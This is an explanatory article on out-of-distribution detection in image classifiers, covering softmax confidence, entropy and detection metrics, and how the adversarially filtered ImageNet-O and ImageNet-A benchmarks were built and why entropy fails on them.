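# Out-of-distribution detection with adversarially filtered outliers and the limits of entropy-based uncertainty

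## How a classifier is tested on inputs outside its classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs for which a machine-learning model has no correct answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that are trained on photographs from a fixed list of classes and, once in use, eventually receive photographs of something else. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but without some extra mechanism it will label it as a dish. The same mistake is dangerous in a self-driving car, where the survey calls for the system to warn the driver and hand over control.

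One common test uses entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its predicted probabilities over the classes. Entropy is higher on many collections of outliers than on ordinary images, but on other collections it hardly helps detect outliers. The best-known of these is ImageNet-O, which contains only outliers that a classifier had labelled with high confidence. How much such a failure should count against entropy depends on what a classifier computes and how researchers use its output to score a detector.

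### From image to predicted class

A classifier computes its answer in stages. The bulk of the network turns the pixels into a feature, a vector that condenses the image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A last layer then gives each class a raw score, the logit, by taking a weighted sum of the feature's entries and adding a constant. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write this step as Wh + b, where h is the feature and each class has one row of W and one entry of b. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

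p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

A classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and horse might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the softmax probabilities are 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for horse.

The classifier has no output for "none of these". Its three probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so it labels a teapot as a cat, a dog or a horse. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0.

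The exponential function turns a small difference in logits into high confidence. A lead of three logits, like the cat's over the dog above, makes one class about twenty times as probable as the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cited this as the reason classifiers rarely make uniform predictions on unfamiliar inputs. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

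A neural network needs anomalous training images to learn an extra class for "none of the above", as *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out. Whoever collects those images has to guess what the outliers will look like. Most detectors therefore leave the classifier unchanged and use the numbers it already produces.

### What counts as an outlier

An unusual image may show an object from a new class, which researchers call a semantic shift, or a familiar class of object that looks different because of unfamiliar conditions, which they call a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a semantic shift in which a vision system encounters a bicycle but has no class for it. Its example of a covariate shift is a system running at night, when the classes may be familiar but performance will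 probably drop. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) define both shifts formally in *ImageNet-OOD*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while the relation P(y|x) between image and label stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the training and test sets share no labels.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the classifier learned to recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier, if it belongs to none of them. If cats are one of those classes, an image of a cat in fog is ID even if the classifier mistakes it for a dog.

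Some researchers also count changes of style or domain as OOD when the classes overlap, as Manchingal (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deep Learning*. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a more recent school that calls an image ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not. Under that definition, the misclassified cat is an outlier and flagging it counts as a correct detection, whereas the class-based definition would count it as a false alarm. Results under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

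Many test sets also mix the two shifts. For example, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects such as cats and airplanes, is often paired with SVHN, a set of house numbers taken from street views. The two sets differ in their classes and in almost everything else about the pictures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues criticize some older outlier sets for looking anomalous from local image statistics alone, which lets a detector do well on them without recognizing the objects.

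### ImageNet-1K and the collection it comes from

A cleaner comparison needs outliers that differ from the training images only in class. ImageNet can supply them. Most people use the name to mean ImageNet-1K, the subset used in an annual recognition contest. According to the project's download page, it has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

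Its parent collection is far larger, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021). Researchers call it ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, depending on how they round. The count depends on the version, because the maintainers have removed 2,702 categories of people from the full collection. The removal did not affect the 1,000 contest classes.

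The makers gathered both collections by the same procedure, so a picture from one of the other 20,000 or so classes should differ from ImageNet-1K in its subject and little else. However, while the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K exclude one another, those of the parent collection overlap because they come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Each picture has a single label, at no fixed level of the hierarchy. Ridnik and colleagues give the example of a chair, which may be labelled "chair" or "furniture". Removing the class "chair" but keeping "furniture" will therefore still leave pictures of chairs in the collection.

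### Turning a prediction into a verdict

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for stranger inputs, and flags every input that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more outliers but also flags more ordinary images.

The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, so less confident predictions get higher scores. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, uses the probabilities of all classes and is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the probability is spread evenly over K classes. This maximum is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

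For the cat above, the MSP is 0.936. The three classes contribute 0.06, 0.14 and 0.07 to the entropy, for a total of 0.27 nats. If a teapot produces the logits 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The MSP falls to 0.58, and the entropy rises to 0.98 nats, close to its maximum. With an entropy threshold of 0.5 nats, the detector accepts the cat and flags the teapot.

With three or more classes, the two scores can disagree. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have an MSP of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. In practice the difference has often been small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from a uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy and so ranks images exactly as entropy does. Its detection results correlated closely with those of MSP.

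Both scores rest on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs give flatter predictions than familiar ones. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) presents this as the intuition behind MSP, with ID samples getting a large probability for some class and outliers possibly getting probabilities much closer to uniform. This is an observation about trained networks, and no theorem guarantees it for a given image. If a teapot produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, neither MSP nor entropy can distinguish it from the cat.

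A flat prediction does not always point to an outlier. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The outcome of a coin toss is an example of the first. Their example of the second is a person wondering whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which a dictionary can settle. A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog leaves a classifier with aleatoric uncertainty, while an object missing from its training data should leave it with epistemic uncertainty. However, "more data removes it" is only a rough definition of epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition can contradict mutual information, the standard measure of the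 epistemic part.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a simple baseline for later methods to beat, and it remains surprisingly competitive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a wide range of scores across several architectures and training methods, and found that simple scores based on the probabilities were still best at detecting misclassified images. For detecting outliers, the ranking depended on the network and on how far the outliers were from the training data.

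### Grading the detector

Three metrics recur in this literature, and all three can be computed from a small invented test. The test has 20 in-distribution (ID) images and 4 outliers, and uses entropy as the anomaly score. The outliers score 1.8, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. Three of the ID images score 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5, and the other seventeen score below 0.3.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution (ID) image. For example, four outliers and 20 ID images make 80 pairs. The outlier that scores 1.8 ranks above all 20 ID images, the one that scores 1.1 above 19, the one that scores 0.7 above 18 and the one that scores 0.4 above 17. The outlier therefore ranks higher in 74 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.925. Random scores would give 0.5.

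AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that are flagged. In the list ordered from the highest score down, precision is 1/1 at the first outlier, 2/3 at the second, 3/5 at the third and 4/7 at the fourth. Averaging these values, a standard way to compute the area, gives 0.71.

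FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, where a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, which puts it at 0.9. The outliers at 0.7 and 0.4 score below 0.9, so FPR95 is 50%. Despite its high AUROC of 0.925, the detector accepts half of the outliers at a threshold that someone might use in practice.

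Unlike the other two metrics, AUPR depends on the share of outliers in the test. If the scores are random, any stretch at the top of the list contains outliers in roughly the same proportion as the whole test. Precision therefore stays near that proportion, which is the chance level for AUPR. In the invented test it is 4/24, or 16.67%. If each outlier appeared five times, the test would have 20 outliers and 20 other inputs, and AUPR would rise even though the detector was no better.

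| Metric | 4 outliers, 20 ID | 20 outliers, 20 ID | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.5 in both |
| AUPR | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.167, then 0.5 |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% | 95% in both |

The first column has the same proportions as the ImageNet-O benchmark, in which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues set 2,000 outliers against the ImageNet validation images of 200 classes. Each class has 50 validation images, so there are 10,000 ID images, and 2,000 outliers among 12,000 images again give a chance level of 16.67%. An AUPR of 0.40 would be a respectable result on this benchmark but worse than guessing on an equal mix, where the chance level is 50%.

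AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive, and some authors choose the ID images instead of the outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both versions. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes as outliers, MSP reached an AUPR of 0.97 for finding the outliers, where chance was 0.67, and 0.89 for finding the ID images, where chance was 0.33. The AUROC was 0.95 either way.

All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident classifier can still be a good detector. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident on real digits. The ordering was less reliable when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text. It was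 on average 93% confident on weblogs, which they described as unusually close to its training data, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

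## How adversarially filtered outliers are collected

The weblogs in the last example happened to be hard for the newspaper tagger. Researchers can also collect hard inputs on purpose, through adversarial filtering. They run a classifier, called the filter model, over a large pool of natural, unmodified examples and keep the ones it fails on as test examples.

A filter model fails on an outlier when it assigns a confident label. Suppose the pool holds two photographs of teapots, and a filter model trained only on cats, dogs and horses labels the first with an MSP of 0.58 and the second with an MSP of 0.94. The first MSP is low enough for a detector to catch the outlier, so that photograph is removed from the pool. The second photograph goes into the test set. This filtering leaves almost no easy outliers in the finished test set, however many the pool contained.

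Most research on adversarial examples concerns altered images instead. An attacker takes a picture x with the label y and looks for a nearly identical picture x′ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

maximize L(x′, y; θ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Here L is the loss, which training minimizes, and θ is the network's weights. The constraint keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues set ε to at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The attack uses the network's gradients to find the altered image x′. A filtered example is instead a real photograph, so a classifier could encounter it in ordinary use, without an attacker.

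Filtered outliers also differ from "near" outliers, which researchers choose because their classes resemble the known ones, whereas adversarial filtering selects images by the network's prediction alone. A dog breed missing from the training classes would be a near outlier. People can judge this resemblance without running a network, but it does not determine the network's prediction. The network might split the probability for an unfamiliar terrier between two known terriers, which would make the image look like an outlier, and yet confidently label a picture of something unrelated to any known class.

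### From language tests to images

Adversarial filtering became popular in tests of common sense for language models. When people write wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, they leave clues in word choice and length that a model can learn to spot without understanding the question. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove these clues from 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. A language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. In every round of filtering, the researchers trained a group of simple models on a random part of the questions to judge endings by style alone. In the remaining questions, they then replaced wrong endings that the group recognized with ones it did not recognize as wrong. The group's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. People still got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best models at the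 time scored below 60%.

BERT, a much stronger language model, soon passed 86% on that test. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it still reached 74.8% when they hid the context and showed it only the endings, which meant that much of its success came from telling human endings from machine-written ones. They built a new test with BERT as the filter model and a better generator of wrong endings. BERT's accuracy on it was 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people.

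Both tests needed a large supply of machine-written wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that instead discards questions from an existing collection. A language model first converts each question into a vector. Each pass then trains 64 linear classifiers on random sets of 10,000 questions and scores each held-out question by how often the classifiers answer it correctly. Among the questions that score at least 75%, AFLite removes up to 500 of the easiest, and it stops when fewer than 500 qualify. This reduced about 47,000 questions to 12,282. The best model at the time scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. Later models narrowed the gap, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4.

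AFLite also works on images. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used it to cut ImageNet to 40% of its size, and the accuracy of their strongest network fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. They intended the algorithm to remove items whose answers a model can guess from accidental clues. However, when they filtered a set of sentence pairs, human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Some of the discarded items had probably been easy even without such clues, and any filter that selects items by whether a model gets them right risks removing items like these.

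AFLite removes the easiest examples from a collection and keeps the rest, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest. In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, co-author Basart (2021) lists this among the differences from the language tests and notes that nobody had previously used adversarial filtering to collect image datasets.

### Building ImageNet-O

To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as in-distribution (ID). They selected classes ranging from goldfish and jellyfish to accordions, umbrellas and pizza, to cover most of the broad categories in the full set. Validation images of these 200 classes serve as the ID examples in the test, and the classifier under test chooses only among these classes. The other 800 classes remain available as training data for detectors that learn from sample outliers.

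The outliers come from ImageNet-22K, the parent collection of ImageNet-1K, after the ImageNet-1K classes were deleted from it. Even a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes has therefore not learned any of the outliers' classes. The remaining classes include "photosphere", the visible surface of the sun, and "verdigris", the green crust on old copper.

Earlier tests of ImageNet detectors used random noise, colored blobs, close-ups of textures and photographs of scenes as outliers, which a detector can often recognize by their general look. ImageNet-22K offers a wide range of objects without this difference in look, because its pictures come from the same collection process as those of ImageNet-1K.

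The team then ran the remaining pictures through a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network they chose because it is widely used. They kept the pictures that the network assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, as measured by MSP, the same score they later used to test detectors. ImageNet-O is therefore a collection of outliers on which MSP had already failed for at least one network.

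In the last step, graduate students memorized the class list and spent several months labeling images by hand for ImageNet-O and its companion set, ImageNet-A. They wanted pictures with a single, recognizable object of the intended class. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, and a photograph of verdigris on a fountain would not be an outlier, because "fountain" is a known class. Some of the selected pictures still contained known objects, which matters for later results.

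The finished set has 2,000 outliers, or ten for every ID class. Basart attributes its modest size to the rarity of anomalies.

### ImageNet-A and the 80 dragonflies

ImageNet-A uses the same idea to test classification. Its 7,500 photographs show known classes, so they are all ID under the class-based definition, and a model should give each one its correct label.

ImageNet-A has its own list of 200 classes, which the team chose so that any mistake would be serious. They argue that confusing a Persian cat with a candle reveals a worse fault in a classifier than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that tend to overlap, such as "pill bottle", "medicine cabinet" and "band-aid", all of which are on the ImageNet-O list. The ImageNet-O test doesn't check which class the network picks, so overlap cannot make an answer wrong, but it may lower the network's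 confidence on ordinary images. Basart notes in another chapter that classifiers with many similar classes divide their probability among them.

The dragonfly class shows how severe the selection was. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The team discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This basic filter left 8,925 photographs.

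A second round limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 appearances, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set. This left a shortlist of 1,452 dragonfly photographs, from which people picked 80, or about one in a thousand of the original photographs, although Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more.

The researchers got some idea of why the networks fail by looking through tens of thousands of candidate images that had fooled the filter. One network labeled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. Another labeled a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. Networks also associated wood with nails and feeders with hummingbirds. Basart suggests that some of these associations may also explain the confident predictions on ImageNet-O.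 This is plausible, because a network that predicts a jack-o'-lantern without a pumpkin needs only a suggestive color or background, which an outlier image can also contain.

The usual remedies barely improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of its images correctly, while ordinary classifiers reach about 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. Training on perturbed images, the standard defense against them, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, reached 7.3%, the highest of the data augmentation methods. Even after fine-tuning on four fifths of ImageNet-A, accuracy on the remaining fifth stayed below 2%. The team did not report the augmentation results for ImageNet-O because these methods hardly helped there either.

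### The first results on ImageNet-O

The original results are in AUPR with the outliers as the positive class, so the chance level is 16.67%. The lowest possible score is about 8.8%, which a detector would get if it ranked all 10,000 ordinary images as stranger than any outlier. Precision at the k-th outlier would then be k/(10,000 + k), and the score is the average of this over the 2,000 outliers. A score of 16% therefore means that the detector's ranking is about as good as a random one, not that it is reversed.

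These are some of the results from the 2021 version of the paper, all with MSP as the anomaly score:

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 15.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Places365 | 1.56% | 14.88% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | 21.86% |

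The ResNet-50 result is unsurprising because the same kind of network and the same score were used to select the outliers. It is near chance, well above the floor of 8.8%, because ResNet-50 is also confident on most ordinary images. The results for the other networks are more informative. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list 25 networks tested with plain MSP, eight of which scored below chance.

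Larger networks and different designs improved scores somewhat. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 1.8 points higher, and Res2Net-152, which rearranges the layers within each block, scored almost six points higher than ResNet-152. Squeeze-and-Excitation, an add-on that reweights a network's internal signals, raised ResNet-50 from 16.20% to 17.52% but ResNet-152 only from 18.00% to 18.65%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer with no convolutions, scored highest at 24.8%, which is only eight points above chance on a scale that goes up to 100%.

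The team also tried three other detectors to check whether MSP was the problem. One trains an added branch of the network to estimate how confident the network should be. It reached 14.3%, about two points less than MSP. Another uses the maximum logit, which is the top class's raw score before softmax. It lowered DenseNet-121's result from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised a large ResNeXt's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Over more than ten networks it was slightly worse than MSP, although Basart found it better than MSP on other ImageNet outlier tests.

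The third method trains the network to predict an image's rotation as an auxiliary task. Earlier work showed that this helps with near outliers. On ImageNet-O, however, ResNet-50's score stayed at 16.2%, which fits the view that near outliers and filtered outliers are hard for different reasons.

The comparison leaves out two well-known methods, Outlier Exposure and ODIN. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on sample outliers, had not worked on full-size ImageNet images when its inventors tried it. ODIN needs outliers to tune its settings, a practice other researchers had criticized. The original paper shows that MSP and three alternatives did badly on ImageNet-O, but it does not test most other kinds of detector.

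### Whether the outliers fool other networks

ImageNet-O would have reflected only ResNet-50's quirks if no other network had failed on it. This could have happened because a network's confidence about an unfamiliar image may come partly from accidents of its training, such as its random initial weights. Selecting the network's worst mistakes from a huge pool favors errors caused by those accidents, and a second network should then do better on the same images. Basart mentions a similar problem with artificial adversarial images from generative models, which often fool one classifier but not new ones.

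The language tests gave mixed evidence on whether filtering makes questions especially hard for the model used as the filter. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) collected questions about everyday physical tasks and filtered them with AFLite, using BERT to represent the questions. BERT then scored 66.8%, below GPT's 69.2%, although BERT was about three times as large and outperformed GPT on most other tests. The filter had made the questions hard for BERT in particular. In *HellaSwag*, by contrast, Zellers and colleagues found that BERT was still the best of the models they tested, even though it had served as the filter.

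Le Bras and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of the difficulty depends on the model used for filtering. They filtered the same sentence pairs with different models, then trained and tested RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on the remaining pairs. Its accuracy fell by 30 points when the filter used RoBERTa's own representations, but by only 13.7 points when it used a much weaker model's. The comparison is not exact, because the weaker filter also left more training data. Still, a good part of the difficulty seems specific to RoBERTa.

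Basart says that a filtered set transfers if networks not used for the filtering do, on average, about as badly as the filter model. On ImageNet-O, the older and smaller networks clearly meet this standard. AlexNet and ResNet-18 scored even lower than ResNet-50, whereas PIQA was easier for the weaker GPT than for BERT. However, a weak network may have a low AUPR because it is too confident about the outliers or because it is unsure about ordinary images, and the metric does not distinguish between these causes.

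It is less clear how well the outliers transfer to the strongest networks. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their examples transfer to vision transformers, and DeiT-base did perform poorly on the outliers. But its score of 24.8% was also much better than ResNet-50's, so some of the difficulty was specific to the filter model or to networks of its generation. An entropy or MSP result on ImageNet-O therefore depends on how closely the tested network resembles a ResNet-50.

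### Why models should not train on ImageNet-22K

A network's score also depends on its training data. Basart advises researchers to train only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, because the outliers come from ImageNet-22K and the test becomes trivial for a model trained on that collection. For example, a network that has learned "verdigris" as a class can recognize it in an outlier picture.

The paper's one such experiment showed a smaller effect than the warning suggests. The team pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, another name for the same collection, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K. Its AUPR rose from 16.20% to 21.86%, which is still far from solving the test. Fine-tuning had presumably replaced the outputs for the 21,000 classes with outputs for 1,000, so the network could no longer output the label "verdigris" even if its features still responded to verdigris in an image.

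Pretraining on Places365, a large set of scenes, lowered the score to 14.88%, so more data alone did not produce the gain. The improvement with ImageNet-21K may have come from better general features, or from the network having already seen some of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues discount the improvement because of this overlap. The same doubt applies to the ImageNet-O score of any later detector whose network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

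## Why filtered outliers have the entropy of ordinary images

The ImageNet-O images were selected using a ResNet-50's confidence, measured by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the other classes, but it helps little in detecting outliers that MSP misses, because a prediction with a very high top probability cannot also have high entropy.

### How a confidence filter limits entropy

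Suppose the top class has probability p, and the other K − 1 classes share the remaining 1 − p. The entropy of the prediction then splits into two parts:

H = h(p) + (1 − p) · H_rest

The first part is the binary entropy, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty about whether the top class is right. H_rest is the entropy among the other classes, after dividing their probabilities by 1 − p so that they add up to one. It is zero if a single runner-up has all the remaining probability, and it reaches ln(K − 1) if the other classes share it equally. When p is at least 0.5, both extremes are possible, which gives

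h(p) ≤ H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) ln(K − 1)

These are the limits in nats for a classifier with 1,000 classes and for one with 200, the number in the ImageNet-O test:

| Top probability | Lowest entropy | Highest, 1,000 classes | Highest, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.15 | 3.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 2.68 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A uniform prediction over 1,000 classes has an entropy of 6.91 nats, so a top probability of 0.9 rules out most of the possible range. The upper limit falls as p rises, so if a filter keeps only images with an MSP of at least 0.9, none of them can have an entropy above 1.02 nats. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their cutoff only as high confidence, so 0.9 is just an example, but any high cutoff limits entropy in the same way.

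Ordinary images that the network recognizes with the same confidence have entropies between the same limits. In the three-class example, the teapot that passed the filter had an MSP of 0.94, which puts its entropy between 0.23 and 0.27 nats. The cat's entropy was 0.27 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats accepts both images.

Images with the same top probability can still differ in entropy. A network might give a terrier of a known breed a probability of 0.9 and put the other 0.1 on one similar breed, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. It might also give an unfamiliar object a top probability of 0.9 but spread the other 0.1 over hundreds of classes, for an entropy near 1.02. Entropy would then separate two images that MSP cannot. But at a top probability of 0.99, entropy can vary by only 0.07 nats. Ordinary images differ from one another by much more than that, since one that could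 plausibly belong to either of two classes may have an entropy of 0.69.

The limits apply only to the network that did the filtering. Another network may give the same picture a top probability of 0.4, and the entropy of its prediction could then be high.

### Why the effect carries over to other networks

How much harder the filtered outliers are for another network to detect depends on whether it also gives them low anomaly scores, such as low entropy. To illustrate with invented numbers, not measurements from ImageNet-O, suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for ID images and 1.8 for outliers. The detector is then good, with an AUROC of Φ(1.8/√2), or about 0.90, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

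The filter now keeps only the outliers that score below 0, which are 3.6% of the pool. Their mean score is −0.40, compared with 1.8 for the whole pool. Each looks more ordinary than at least half of the ID images, so the AUROC on the filter model must be below 0.5, and it is 0.36.

A second network has the same AUROC of 0.90 before filtering, but the outliers it scores as most unusual only partly match those of the filter model. The surviving outliers lie 2.20 below the outlier average on the filter model's score. On the second network's score, they lie only ρ × 2.20 below it on average, where ρ is the correlation between the two networks' scores among outliers. If ρ is 0.8, they lie 1.76 below it, so their mean score is 0.04, almost the same as that of ID images.

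| Correlation with the filter model | Mean score of kept outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the filter model itself) | −0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

This is regression toward the mean, because some outliers passed the filter through chance effects of training that the second network does not share. A stricter filter makes every row worse except the last. If it kept one outlier in a thousand, the AUROC at a correlation of 0.8 would fall below 0.25.

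Real networks are likely to agree because ImageNet classifiers learn the same classes from the same photographs, and some outliers look like those classes to almost any observer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O includes pictures of T. rex, which resemble the known class "triceratops". A network that has learned to recognize a triceratops will probably respond similarly to a T. rex, whatever its initial weights. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with artificially altered images, which earlier work had found to transfer mostly within one family of networks.

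In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of filter model matters for language tests. They filtered the evaluation questions of four tests with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, then tested separately trained versions of the 18 models on the remaining questions. Stronger filter models generally left questions that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model.

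The drop was largest for models that came from the same pretrained network as the filter, as the invented example predicts when the correlation is high. The weakest models, by contrast, did slightly better on three of the tests as the filter grew stronger. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, so a filtered set can be unreliable for judging which of two models is better. The filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so selecting for failure picks up doubtful labels as well as hard questions.

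The pattern is less consistent for image networks. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) tested MSP on a range of architectures in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data. DPN-98, which arranges its layers differently from a ResNet, had the best AUROC and AUPR, but ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the filter model, had the best FPR95. Similarity to the filter model is evidently not the only influence on detection performance, and which network performs best can depend on the metric.

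### Entropies measured on ImageNet-O

Researchers still use ImageNet-O to compare detectors, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Readers cannot tell how high or low the entropies are from an AUROC alone, but *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) reports both AUROCs and entropies. It compares six models, all based on ResNet-50, the architecture of the filter model.

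One model is a plain network with a softmax output. The deep ensemble combines five networks, and the epistemic neural network, also an ensemble method, has three members here. The Laplace-bridge and function-space models are Bayesian, so they average over many plausible settings of the network. The random-set network, the paper's own proposal, gives probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes.

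| Model | Entropy on ImageNet | Entropy on ImageNet-O | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 2.972 ± 2.108 | 3.659 ± 3.771 | 60.38% | 55.16% |
| Deep ensemble | 1.532 ± 1.325 | 1.775 ± 1.343 | 55.37% | 53.20% |
| Epistemic neural network | 1.395 ± 1.510 | 1.617 ± 1.597 | 54.67% | 43.73% |
| Plain network | 6.386 ± 1.388 | 6.575 ± 1.512 | 54.28% | 48.73% |
| Function-space Bayesian | 1.328 ± 1.966 | 1.637 ± 1.328 | 50.55% | 49.88% |
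| Laplace-bridge Bayesian | 2.471 ± 2.972 | 1.383 ± 0.028 | 41.08% | 30.99% |

These entropies are almost certainly in bits, not nats. The same paper lists an entropy of 2.70 for a prediction over ten classes, which is above the maximum in nats of ln 10, or 2.30. In bits, the maximum is 3.32 for ten classes and 9.97 for a thousand. Multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to nats, so the deep ensemble's means are 1.06 and 1.23 nats. The AUROC is the same in either unit.

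Five of the six models have a higher average entropy on the outliers, as they should, but the differences are small. The deep ensemble's means are 0.243 apart, with standard deviations of more than 1.3. If the entropies followed normal distributions, the AUROC would be

Φ(0.243 / √(1.325² + 1.343²)) = 0.551

which is very close to the measured 55.37%. The same calculation gives 54.0% for the epistemic neural network and 53.7% for the plain network, each within a point of the measured value. It is less accurate for the random-set network, where it gives 56.3%, and for the function-space model, where it gives 55.2%. Real entropies need not be normally distributed.

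Detectors based on softmax confidence usually do much better than this. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects earlier results, which are mostly between about 78% and 99%, although many come from small data sets such as CIFAR-10.

### What overlapping standard deviations do not prove

Manchingal and colleagues explain the poor separation by noting that the outliers' entropies almost fall within one standard deviation of those of ordinary images. That overlap alone does not prove that detection fails. In the invented example before filtering, the ranges within one standard deviation of the mean are −1 to 1 for ID scores and 0.8 to 2.8 for outlier scores. These ranges overlap, yet the AUROC is 0.90.

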